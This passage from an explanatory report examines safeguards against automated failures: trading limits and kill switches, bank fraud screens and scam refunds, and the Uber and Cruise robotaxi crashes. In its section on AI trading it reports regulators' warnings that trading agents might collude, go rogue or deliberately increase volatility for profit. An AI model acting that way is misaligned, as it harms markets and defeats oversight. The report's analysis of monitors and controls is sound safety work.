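| Testing and double-checking new code | Prevention | Faults that appear only in live trading |
| Limit on each order's size or price | Detection with an automatic block | Many small orders at normal prices |
| Limit on the firm's total position | Severity reduction | Wrong trades below the limit |
| Kill switch | Response to a detected failure | Trades already executed |
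| Circuit breaker | Severity reduction | Losses that barely move prices |
| Cancellation of erroneous trades | Reversal after detection | Unintended trades at ordinary prices |

The limit on each order is hard to classify for the same reason the drilling jig is. It counts as prevention if the team treats it as part of the trading system, and as detection if the team treats it as a check on that system's output.

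Firms seem to have improved since these accidents. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. At many firms, an order that breached a limit could not leave the internal gateway. Firms also tested new algorithms with small, closely watched trades. Weaknesses were more often in the oversight of the controls. Some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for them, and some compliance staff did not understand how they worked. Ten firms is a small sample, and the review relied largely on the firms' own assessments and documents.

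### When a limit blocks a good order

The main objection to tight limits is that they also stop legitimate orders. In the formula for expected loss, each such stop is a false alarm, and in trading it can cost much more than a few minutes of a clerk's time.

In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup planned to buy and sell that number at the day's closing price. The two orders should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

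Staff noticed the rejected purchase first and split it into two parts. The first part, an order for 2 million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction, but the second was too late. Staff did not notice the rejected sale until the auction had ended. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit worked as intended, but it blocked both orders, so staff had to rebuild a linked trade in a hurry. Citigroup later changed its software to check orders against each exchange's limits and stay within them. A firm that automates trading with AI needs to take similar care with linked orders, because blocking only one half of a balanced trade can leave the firm with the risk that the blocked half was meant to remove.

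People are also tempted to loosen tight limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, the firm raised the threshold to 15%. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the setting until after the 2022 error. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. A firm could avoid such an oversight by giving every loosened limit an expiry date.

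The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders had changed a maximum-value setting in another trading system 985 times in about 14 months without the required approval. If traders can change a limit themselves, they can in effect override it as they would a warning.

Firms can reduce the conflict by setting two thresholds. A basket moderately larger than usual could require a second person's approval, while one far larger than the desk ever trades would be cancelled automatically. If a desk rarely sells more than $100 million at once, requiring a second approval above that amount would delay few good orders and would have caught the $444 billion basket. It could also catch the $580 million typing error that a $4 billion limit lets through. The second person should have to enter the intended value independently, since someone who only clicks "OK"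 may miss the same error as the first trader.

Automated strategies that trade in fractions of a second usually can't wait for approval, so they need automatic limits based on their normal trading. The firm has to accept that these limits will sometimes stop a profitable order. This drawback matters least for limits on total positions and losses, because the profit lost on one order is usually small compared with a loss that could bankrupt the firm.

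### What regulators have said about AI trading

Regulators have mostly warned about what AI agents might do, because firms still give these agents little freedom to trade. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reports on the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which said that many models might adopt similar strategies and make price swings larger. Models might also learn that volatility is profitable and act to increase it.

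In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. The Bank rejected this and said it was simulating AI agents that copy one another's behaviour (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

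In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden considers it unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes, and asks whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse.

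American regulators are at an earlier stage. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, scheduled a panel for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules should apply to autonomous trading agents, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Traders still thought agents were a long way from doing their job, partly because an agent might go rogue (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*), though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

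A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 partly supports both views. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of the financial firms that answered the full survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so the shares for trading alone may differ.

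Business Quarter also reports the Bank's view that agents could strain markets even if each one works as intended. In that case there may be no AI failure for a firm to prevent or detect, and its own limits may not help. Suppose 50 firms each allow their agents to sell up to $100 million of shares in five minutes. If all the agents react to the same news, they could sell $5 billion, more than three times what Citigroup sold by mistake, without breaching any firm's limit. Only a safeguard that covers the whole market, such as a circuit breaker, could respond to the total.

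## Payments: screening transfers that can or cannot be reversed

A customer can dispute a card purchase months after making it, but a bank transfer to a criminal may be impossible to recover within minutes. Banks use AI fraud screens to decide which payments to allow. A screen can fail by letting a fraudulent payment through or by blocking a genuine one.

### How long the money stays within reach

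| Payment | Time until the money is out of reach | Who usually bears the loss from fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Often about four months, the usual period for a dispute | The card issuer, the merchant or the merchant's bank |
| Instant bank transfer | Minutes, or until the recipient moves the money on | The customer's bank if the customer did not authorise it. In a scam, the customer, unless the banks have to refund it |
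| Cryptocurrency transfer | Seconds to about an hour | The customer |

A card payment is reversible because the merchant's bank has agreed to return the money if a dispute goes against the merchant. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank reclaims the payment from the merchant's bank, which then collects it from the merchant. The customer can therefore get a refund even if the merchant has spent the money and disappeared.

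Instant transfers have no such arrangement. A euro instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds, and Britain's Faster Payments system is similarly quick. Criminals often direct the money to a mule account, whose owner passes on stolen funds, and then move it through other accounts. The victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left, but this rarely recovers much. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that victims' banks recovered 16% of the money in scam claims that qualified for a refund, and recovered nothing in 72% of those claims.

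No bank can recall a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it. An exchange can freeze coins still in one of its accounts, but a criminal with a private wallet can ignore any request to return them. Victims often have to send money from their bank to an exchange first, and that transfer may be the last one a bank can stop.

### Why scams are harder to screen

In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent, for example with stolen card details. In a scam, which British banks call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal persuades the customer to pay. The figures below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports the association's latest data.

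| UK figures | Unauthorised fraud | Scams |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in 2025 | £703.4 million | £576.4 million |
| Cases in 2025 | 3.81 million | 248,070 |
| Average loss per case in 2025 | £184 | £2,323 |
| Losses in the first half of 2026 | £343.5 million | £316 million |
| Change from the first half of 2025 | −2% | +22% |

The law protects victims of unauthorised fraud, and banks refund almost all of them, according to UK Finance (2026). Scam victims got back 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026.

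A screen can detect unauthorised fraud from signs that someone else is using the account, such as a new device, an unusual location or a change in typing style. These signs are missing in a scam because customers use their own phones and pass the security checks themselves. UK Finance adds that investment scams often start with small payments that look normal, and that customers who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025.

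The two kinds of fraud can overlap. Criminals trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to add a stolen card to a digital wallet. The customer has been deceived but has not authorised the purchases that follow.

Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, and about the same share in the first half of 2026. This is the closest available figure to a catch rate by value on real payments. It covers all the banks' controls, so it does not show how much the AI contributed, and it leaves out genuine payments that banks stopped by mistake. There is no comparable figure for scams.

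### Choosing a threshold

Developers train a fraud-screening model on past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. The model uses details of each new payment, such as the amount, the device, the customer's habits and the history of the receiving account, to calculate a score, which is ideally the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank stops payments that score above a threshold.

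The formula for expected loss also gives the best threshold. Suppose a payment has a probability s of being fraudulent. Stopping it saves H − R if it is fraudulent and costs C if it is genuine, so the bank should stop it when:

s > C / (C + H − R)

In these examples, H is the loss from a missed fraud after any later recovery, and the residual harm R is zero.

| Payment | Loss if fraud goes through | Cost of stopping a genuine payment | Stop if the score is above |
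|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 transfer that nobody can recover | £2,000 | £10 | 0.5% |
| £2,000 payment of which the bank can later recover £1,600 | £400 | £10 | 2.4% |
| £130 card purchase that nobody can recover | £130 | £10 | 7.1% |
| £2,000 transfer to secure a flat that the customer would otherwise lose | £2,000 | £500 | 20% |

The harder a payment is to reverse, the lower the fraud score at which a bank should intervene. But at a score of 0.5%, 199 of every 200 payments are genuine, and refusing them all would anger customers. At low scores, the bank can instead ask the customer a question in the banking app, which takes a few seconds, and keep holds and refusals for higher scores. The answer may also reveal whether the payment is urgent, which the model cannot detect.

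British banks seem to be moving in this direction. Some told Frontier Economics that they had replaced simple limits on value with interventions that depend on the type of scam, the amount and the customer's risk. One firm introduced new machine-learning models along with holds, clearer name checks and warning screens, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. This is weak evidence for the models, because the firm made the forecast itself and changed several things at once.

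### Late and missing fraud labels

A bank usually learns that its screen missed a scam only when the victim reports it. Frontier Economics found that 80% of the reported value of scams between April and December 2023 was reported within six months. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, though that estimate comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims. Some scams are never labelled as scams because, according to one survey, only half of victims ask for their money back.

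Because of these delays, data on payments from the past few months will include scams that nobody has reported yet, labelled as genuine. A model retrained on this data learns to pass similar payments. Waiting a year gives more accurate labels, but the scams in the data may be out of date by then.

Delays in reporting scams also make a new version of a screen look safer than it is. Suppose the new version misses 200 scams in its first month, and victims report 60 of them by the end of that month. If the bank compares those 60 with 150 reported scams that the old version missed in an earlier month, for which nearly all reports have arrived, it will wrongly conclude that the new version is better. Frontier Economics avoided a similar error by counting only scams reported within six months of the payment, both before and after the rules it was studying. A bank can also set the same reporting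 period for each version of its screen.

If a bank refuses a payment and the customer gives up, the bank may never learn whether the payment was genuine. It could let through a small random sample of the low-value, borderline payments it would otherwise stop, and refund any losses. This would cost some money, but would show how often the screen is wrong near its threshold.

### How fraudsters adapt

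Fraudsters change their methods when banks improve their defences. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record high. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to stronger customer checks, which criminals now often get around by tricking people into revealing passcodes. Smaller thefts are also harder to screen economically, because each theft caught saves less money while a false alarm costs as much as before. Unauthorised fraud cases fell 17% in the first half of 2026, so the number of cases may have peaked.

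Scammers may also split the money into smaller payments. In advance fee scams, where victims pay a deposit or fee for something that never arrives, the average number of payments per case rose from 2.3 in 2024 to 3.5 in 2025. A screen that examines each payment separately could miss the pattern, just as a limit on single orders would have missed Knight Capital's many small trades. Adding up everything a customer has sent to the same payee would help, unless the scammer keeps changing accounts.

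The receiving bank can provide a fairly independent check. It can see that an account opened last month is receiving money from strangers and sending it on within minutes, although it cannot see how the victim normally behaves. A scammer who has won the victim's trust still has to get past this check. Many British banks have strengthened such monitoring since 2023.

### Payee checks, caps and holds

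Checking the payee's name before a transfer reduces the number of scams the screen has to assess. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a payer enters matches the name on the receiving account. The largest British banks introduced a similar check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. This check could also catch errors by the invoice-paying agent that check digits cannot, such as using a genuine account number that belongs to another supplier.

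The name check works against redirection scams, in which the victim means to pay someone legitimate but a criminal supplies different account details. It helps much less when the victim knows the payee's name and wrongly trusts them, as in most investment and romance scams. UK Finance's figures are consistent with this pattern. Redirection scams fell from over half of scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses to dishonest payees rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. The figures do not prove that name checks caused the shift, because banks also introduced other warnings and ran publicity campaigns.

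If the payee's name doesn't match the name on the account, the payer only gets a warning, which they can override. A scammer can tell the victim in advance that the account is in a colleague's name. A company can be stricter with its own AI agent by having software block every payment with a mismatched name until someone has phoned the supplier.

Caps reduce losses even when the screen misses a scam. The average investment scam in 2025 took about £14,900 in roughly four payments of £3,900. A £5,000 cap on each payment would not affect payments of that size, but a £5,000 cap on the total sent to a new payee in the first month would stop the second payment. Such a cap would also delay people buying a car or paying a builder. If customers can raise their own caps, the increase should take effect only after a day or so, because a scammer may be on the phone telling them to raise the cap.

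Holding a suspicious payment gives the bank time to question it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that British law normally requires a payment to reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days, according to the FCA. FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) sets out the conditions. By the end of the first business day after the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to decide whether to send it, and it must tell the payer about the delay.

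The screen has to flag an instant transfer before the money leaves, so the longer legal limit does not help if a scam gets a low score. Four days is also short compared with the months a victim of an investment scam can take to realize the truth. The hold therefore works only if the bank uses it to change the customer's mind. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often have to speak to customers directly to break the scammer's "spell".

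Branch staff can also notice things that payment data would not show. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work returned to their bank because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two men in the van on suspicion of fraud.

### Moving the loss to the banks

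Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of scams carried out by domestic bank transfer. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. Victims must claim within 13 months. A bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was particularly careless. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency.

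According to the PSR's latest figures (2026), victims got back 88% of the money in qualifying claims between October 2024 and March 2026. Nearly a third of claims did not qualify, some because they were ordinary disputes with a seller. UK Finance's figure of 65% is lower mainly because it also covers international payments and larger companies.

Victims got back 88% of the money, but their banks recovered only about 16%, so the banks fund most of each refund and the criminals keep most of what they stole. The rules give banks a financial reason to stop fraud, which they lack when they expect to pay nothing. This matters most for receiving banks, which previously had little to lose from a mule account. If a bank expects to pay half of a £2,000 scam and a false alarm costs it £10, it should stop the transfer once its fraud score reaches about 1%.

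Frontier Economics estimates that domestic scam losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on controls and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This suggests that the rules contributed to the fall. However, the firms with the highest rates also had the most room to improve, and no comparable group of firms was exempt from the rules.

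The fall seems to conflict with UK Finance's rising totals because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment was made. UK Finance objects that counting by payment date misses investment and romance scams that victims have not yet reported. Frontier Economics acknowledges this gap and draws no conclusion about such slow scams, so the evidence of a fall is strongest for scams that victims notice within a few months.

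Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rules don't cover. Losses from international scams against personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase came from scammers switching away from domestic transfers, it would cancel about half of the £73 million saving. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rules began.

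Another worry was that customers would become careless if they expected a refund. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but they also said this exception was hard to use, so the low figure is weak evidence that customers stayed careful. A better reason to doubt that people became careless is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy. The PSR plans a formal consultation in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

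### Payments by AI agents

When an AI agent pays on a customer's behalf, the bank screening the payment loses some of its best evidence of fraud. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-prevention companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe how banks look for subtle changes in how customers use their accounts. An agent does not hesitate or type differently when a scammer is pressing it to pay. It may also routinely buy from unfamiliar shops at three in the morning, which would look suspicious if a person did it.

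Responsibility is also less clear when an agent makes the payment. The British refund rules apply when someone deceives a consumer into authorising a payment. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong company, there may be no deception. If a fake shop fools the agent, the customer has not seen the shop, and the bank may dispute whether the customer authorised the payment. Customers therefore can't be sure that the refund rules cover either case.

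There is little direct evidence on how much money agents lose. UK Finance's categories don't separate payments made by agents from those made by people. Few financial firms have broadly autonomous agents, so losses so far may be a poor guide to losses under wider use. The incidents Wang and colleagues collected suggest that people will often have too little time to intervene. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin expect criminals to use agents to scale up their attacks, although both sell fraud protection.

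Agents also have advantages. They can check every payee's name, and a romance scammer would struggle to persuade an agent that is allowed to pay only listed suppliers. But a fake invoice that fools one agent may fool thousands of its copies on the same day, which makes a cap on total spending more important.

A customer can also choose how the agent pays. An agent with a low-limit card can still buy from a fake shop, but the customer can dispute the purchase. If the agent made the same mistake with an instant transfer or cryptocurrency, the customer would have little hope of getting the money back. The safer default is to let agents pay by card and require a person's approval for irreversible payments.

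### What refunds and unblocked accounts leave behind

A refund can replace lost money but may come too late to prevent other harm. British banks closed 82% of scam claims within five business days and 98% within 35. The remaining 2% were almost 9,000 claims over 18 months. If a victim loses the rent money three days before it is due, a refund a week later restores the balance but does not undo the missed payment or a late fee.

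The share of scam losses refunded also varied between banks, from 21% to 94%, though some of the variation comes from how firms recorded their data. Even when a claim succeeds, if the bank deducts £100 from the refund, a victim who lost £671, the average for a purchase scam, bears 15% of the loss.

Distress can remain after a full refund. BioCatch's *UK Finance Half-Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) cites a government survey in which 86% of fraud victims felt anger, 73% stress and 63% anxiety. These figures don't separate victims who got their money back from those who didn't, so they don't show how much a refund helps. R in the expected-loss formula should therefore include an amount for delay and distress even when the bank refunds all the money.

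A false alarm can cause similar harm to someone no criminal has targeted. Suppose a man sells his car to a stranger and uses the money the same afternoon to buy another. Receiving a large payment from an unknown person and sending it on within hours is typical of a mule account, so the screen may lead the bank to freeze his account. He notices the error as soon as his card stops working, but only the bank can correct it. Until it does, he may be unable to buy food, and his rent and loan payments may fail.

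Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had added friction in some cases, with limited evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses. That is reassuring about the average customer, but a few people could still suffer badly. The refund rules may add to the problem. A bank pays for the scams it misses, while the customer bears most of the harm from a wrongful freeze, so the bank has a reason to set its threshold for freezing payments too low.

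Banks can limit this harm by stopping the suspicious payment and leaving the rest of the account usable. If they must freeze the account, they could still allow payments for rent, food and regular bills up to a modest cap. They should also authorize a person to lift the freeze and set a deadline for that person to review it, which should be a matter of hours if the customer has no other account.

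## Autonomous vehicles: seconds to detect a failure and respond

A car at 45 mph travels 20 metres for every second spent deciding how to respond to a failure, whereas a bank can hold a suspicious payment for days. The time available depends on what has gone wrong.

### Broken parts, misread scenes and unsuitable conditions

| Failure | Example | Time to harm | Can the vehicle detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
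| A part breaks | A camera stops sending images | Seconds, or much longer if a backup takes over | Usually |
| The software misreads the scene | It takes a pedestrian for a vehicle | A few seconds at most | Often not |
| The car is in conditions it was not built for | Heavy rain, or a road missing from its map | Seconds to minutes | Its location, yes. Other conditions, only in part |

Uber's 2018 test cars had alarms for some of these failures, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated a fatal crash involving one of the cars. One alarm sounded if a fault in a sensor or another part made the self-driving system switch off. Another sounded before a car reached the edge of its mapped area, and the software would not drive outside that area. Uber also ruled out driving in heavy rain and snow, but the person in the driver's seat had to notice those conditions.

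There was no alarm for a misread scene, and on the fatal trip the system reported no sensor or system failures.

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. Even within that domain, the software may be unable to handle some situations. Uber tested on city streets at night, where people sometimes cross outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for this. The car was within its operational design domain, so checking its location or the weather would have found nothing wrong.

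### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

| Time before impact | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle | Software that expected people to cross outside crosswalks |
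| 5.2 to 2.6 s | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", then chose "bicycle" | Keeping the record of her movement after each switch |
| 2.5 s | The software expected the bicycle to continue along the next lane | Volvo's own collision warning, which Uber had disabled |
| 1.5 s | The software saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Slowing down for an object it could not identify |
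| 1.2 s | The software recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Braking hard at once |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown | Almost nothing |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer | Almost nothing |

The software used an object's type and past positions to predict its path. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the lane it was in.

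This failure was preventable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. After the crash, Uber changed the software to expect such crossings and to keep an object's history. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognized the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging but limited, because the developers already knew what the software would encounter.

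Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. It applied when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. After the delay, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

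The car was roughly 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph. But with the system's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. So removing the delay would have achieved little unless the system was also allowed to brake more abruptly.

Uber later phased out the delay and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. It reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. The trade-off may have been less severe than Uber feared, although other software improvements could also explain the result.

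### The driver as a fallback

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. She could have seen the pedestrian clearly once the car came out of a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact. By the NTSB's calculation, she would then have had to brake within 1.9 seconds. This limit seems too strict. The NTSB apparently subtracted the car's full stopping time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed in the same time. Calculating from distance instead gives about 2.6 seconds.

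Even that is short for someone who is not already watching the road. Earlier on the same trip, the system warned the operator that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds after the curve, she would have hit the pedestrian at about 27 mph. One takeover is weak evidence about drivers in general, but an alarm prompted this one. There was no alarm at the curve, so she would also have had to notice the danger herself.

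The accident analysis site Visual Expert argues that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision, and objects to blaming the operator when Uber had given her a task that people are bad at. The NTSB also says people are very poor at monitoring automation, and cites research showing that they are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Making the software more reliable can therefore make the operator less likely to notice when it does fail.

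Uber made this worse by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Supervisors also rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at the operators. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Such a chime may come too late in a particular emergency, because the operator can have only a few seconds to respond. It is more useful for revealing a habit of looking away from the road. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A chime set to three seconds could have warned both her and her supervisor well before the pedestrian appeared.

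These problems also affect assisted driving (Level 2 on the standard 0 to 5 scale of automation), where the car steers and adjusts its speed but the driver must watch the road constantly. A carmaker can count the driver as only a weak safeguard. The NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes involving such cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

In a driverless service, nobody in the car has to watch the road, so the vehicle must respond to emergencies itself. But most of the cars in the robotaxi service that Tesla launched in Austin in 2025 still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, according to TechYes (2026). Their crash record would therefore be little evidence of how the same software performs without a monitor.

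### What remote assistants can do

Driverless cars can ask a person in a distant control room for help. Waymo has about 70 of these assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, so the assistants cannot watch each car continuously.

Remote assistants also do not normally drive the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's assistants give the car advice, and only a special team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff occasionally drive its cars.

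Waymo (2026) reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A picture has to reach the assistant and an answer has to come back, so 0.3 or 0.5 seconds pass even if the assistant answers instantly. At 30 mph, the car travels four to seven metres in that time. The assistant also needs time to understand an unfamiliar scene, and half of all transmissions take longer than the median.

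Remote help suits a car that has already stopped, such as one whose software cannot determine whether it may drive around roadworks, but it is too slow to prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Help may also be slow when many cars need it at once. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, 300 cars request help, and each request takes two minutes. With 70 assistants, the last cars would wait eight minutes. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few assistants when a single event affects the whole fleet.

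Another risk is that the assistant gives bad advice. Every company told the Senate inquiry that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but Senator Markey's office (2026), which ran the inquiry, says that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The claim is also doubtful because a car requests help when its software cannot interpret the scene, and the same problem may prevent it from recognizing bad advice.

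None of the companies told the inquiry how often their remote staff intervene. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, safety engineer Koopman (2026) argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Outsiders can judge that from crashes, but they can't tell how much of that safety depends on the assistants.

### Speed limits, more sensors and a separate brake

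Since people are often too slow to intervene, designers have to build most of the protection into the car or its operating limits. Lower speed is the simplest option. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency about 22 metres from the pedestrian. At 30 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 13 metres, so it could have started braking about 0.7 seconds later and still stopped in time. At the car's actual 43 mph, the same braking could not have prevented the collision.

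Operating limits work best when software enforces them. Uber's cars could not drive themselves outside the mapped area, which ruled out self-driving failures on unmapped roads. The limits on rain and snow were weaker because they depended on an operator's judgement. Every limit also makes the service less useful, and a speed limit can create a hazard if it makes the car much slower than the surrounding traffic.

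The car that killed the pedestrian in Tempe had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The failure came afterwards, in the software that combined their data, so more sensors would probably not have saved her. If a single program interprets the data from overlapping sensors, a fault in that program can undermine all of them.

A separate emergency brake avoids much of this weakness because it has its own software and a much simpler task. The Volvo came with one. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

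The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British test organization, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had disabled Volvo's system because both companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on. Adding an independent safeguard can require changes to the main system, so designers should plan for them early.

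A separate brake also has to avoid false alarms. A 2024 recall notice for the robotaxi company Cruise, published by the federal vehicle safety regulator, warns that unexpected braking can lead to a rear-end collision (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*). Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes a Cruise car that began a left turn, then stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, and the driver behind braked just in time.

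Designers can reduce false alarms by letting the separate brake act only when a collision is almost certain. The brake will then act late, so it will make some collisions less severe rather than prevent them. This design makes sense if the main software handles most hazards earlier and more gently.

### What perception monitors achieve

A perception monitor tries to detect a misread scene while the car is driving. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes one that compares the outputs of different parts of the driving software. Suppose one program lists the obstacles in the laser data, another lists those in the camera images, and a third merges the two lists. If the camera list lacks a pedestrian who appears on the other two, the most likely explanation is that the camera program is wrong.

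With many such comparisons, the monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the mismatches. Other versions estimate the most probable faults or learn from examples which patterns indicate a failure. The monitor can also compare outputs over time, so it might have reacted to the repeated classification changes in Tempe.

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors in a simulator on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In realistic scenarios, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident, and they typically ran in less than five milliseconds. The limits of comparing programs are a bigger obstacle than computing time. Comparison cannot detect a mistake that every program makes, and the number of simultaneous faults the monitors can identify depends on how much the programs overlap.

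Another approach is to predict when errors are likely. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor to group driving images by conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and contrast, then learn readable rules about which groups lead to errors. For example, perception might be reliable on a city street on a clear day but not when the image is dark and blurred.

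The method also allows for small samples. If the software misreads 20 of 1,000 images in a group, the measured error rate is 2%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

A cautious developer would therefore assume a rate of 2.9% when deciding whether the car may drive in those conditions.

On recorded driving data, this monitor increased safety more than rival monitors while letting the car continue its trip. It could help developers set better operating limits, but it would not catch a rare error on a clear day. Recorded data also cannot show what happens after an alarm, when the car brakes or pulls over and other drivers react.

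### The Cruise crash and the wrong safe state

When a driverless car can't continue, it should move to a safe state. Pulling over is often a good choice, since a car that stops in traffic may get hit or block an ambulance. But in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs a crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the lane next to the Cruise car hit her and threw her into its path. The Cruise car ran her over at about 19 mph.

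| Time after the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stopped |
| 1.83 s | The car started to pull over, dragging the woman |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connected and saw the car pulling over |
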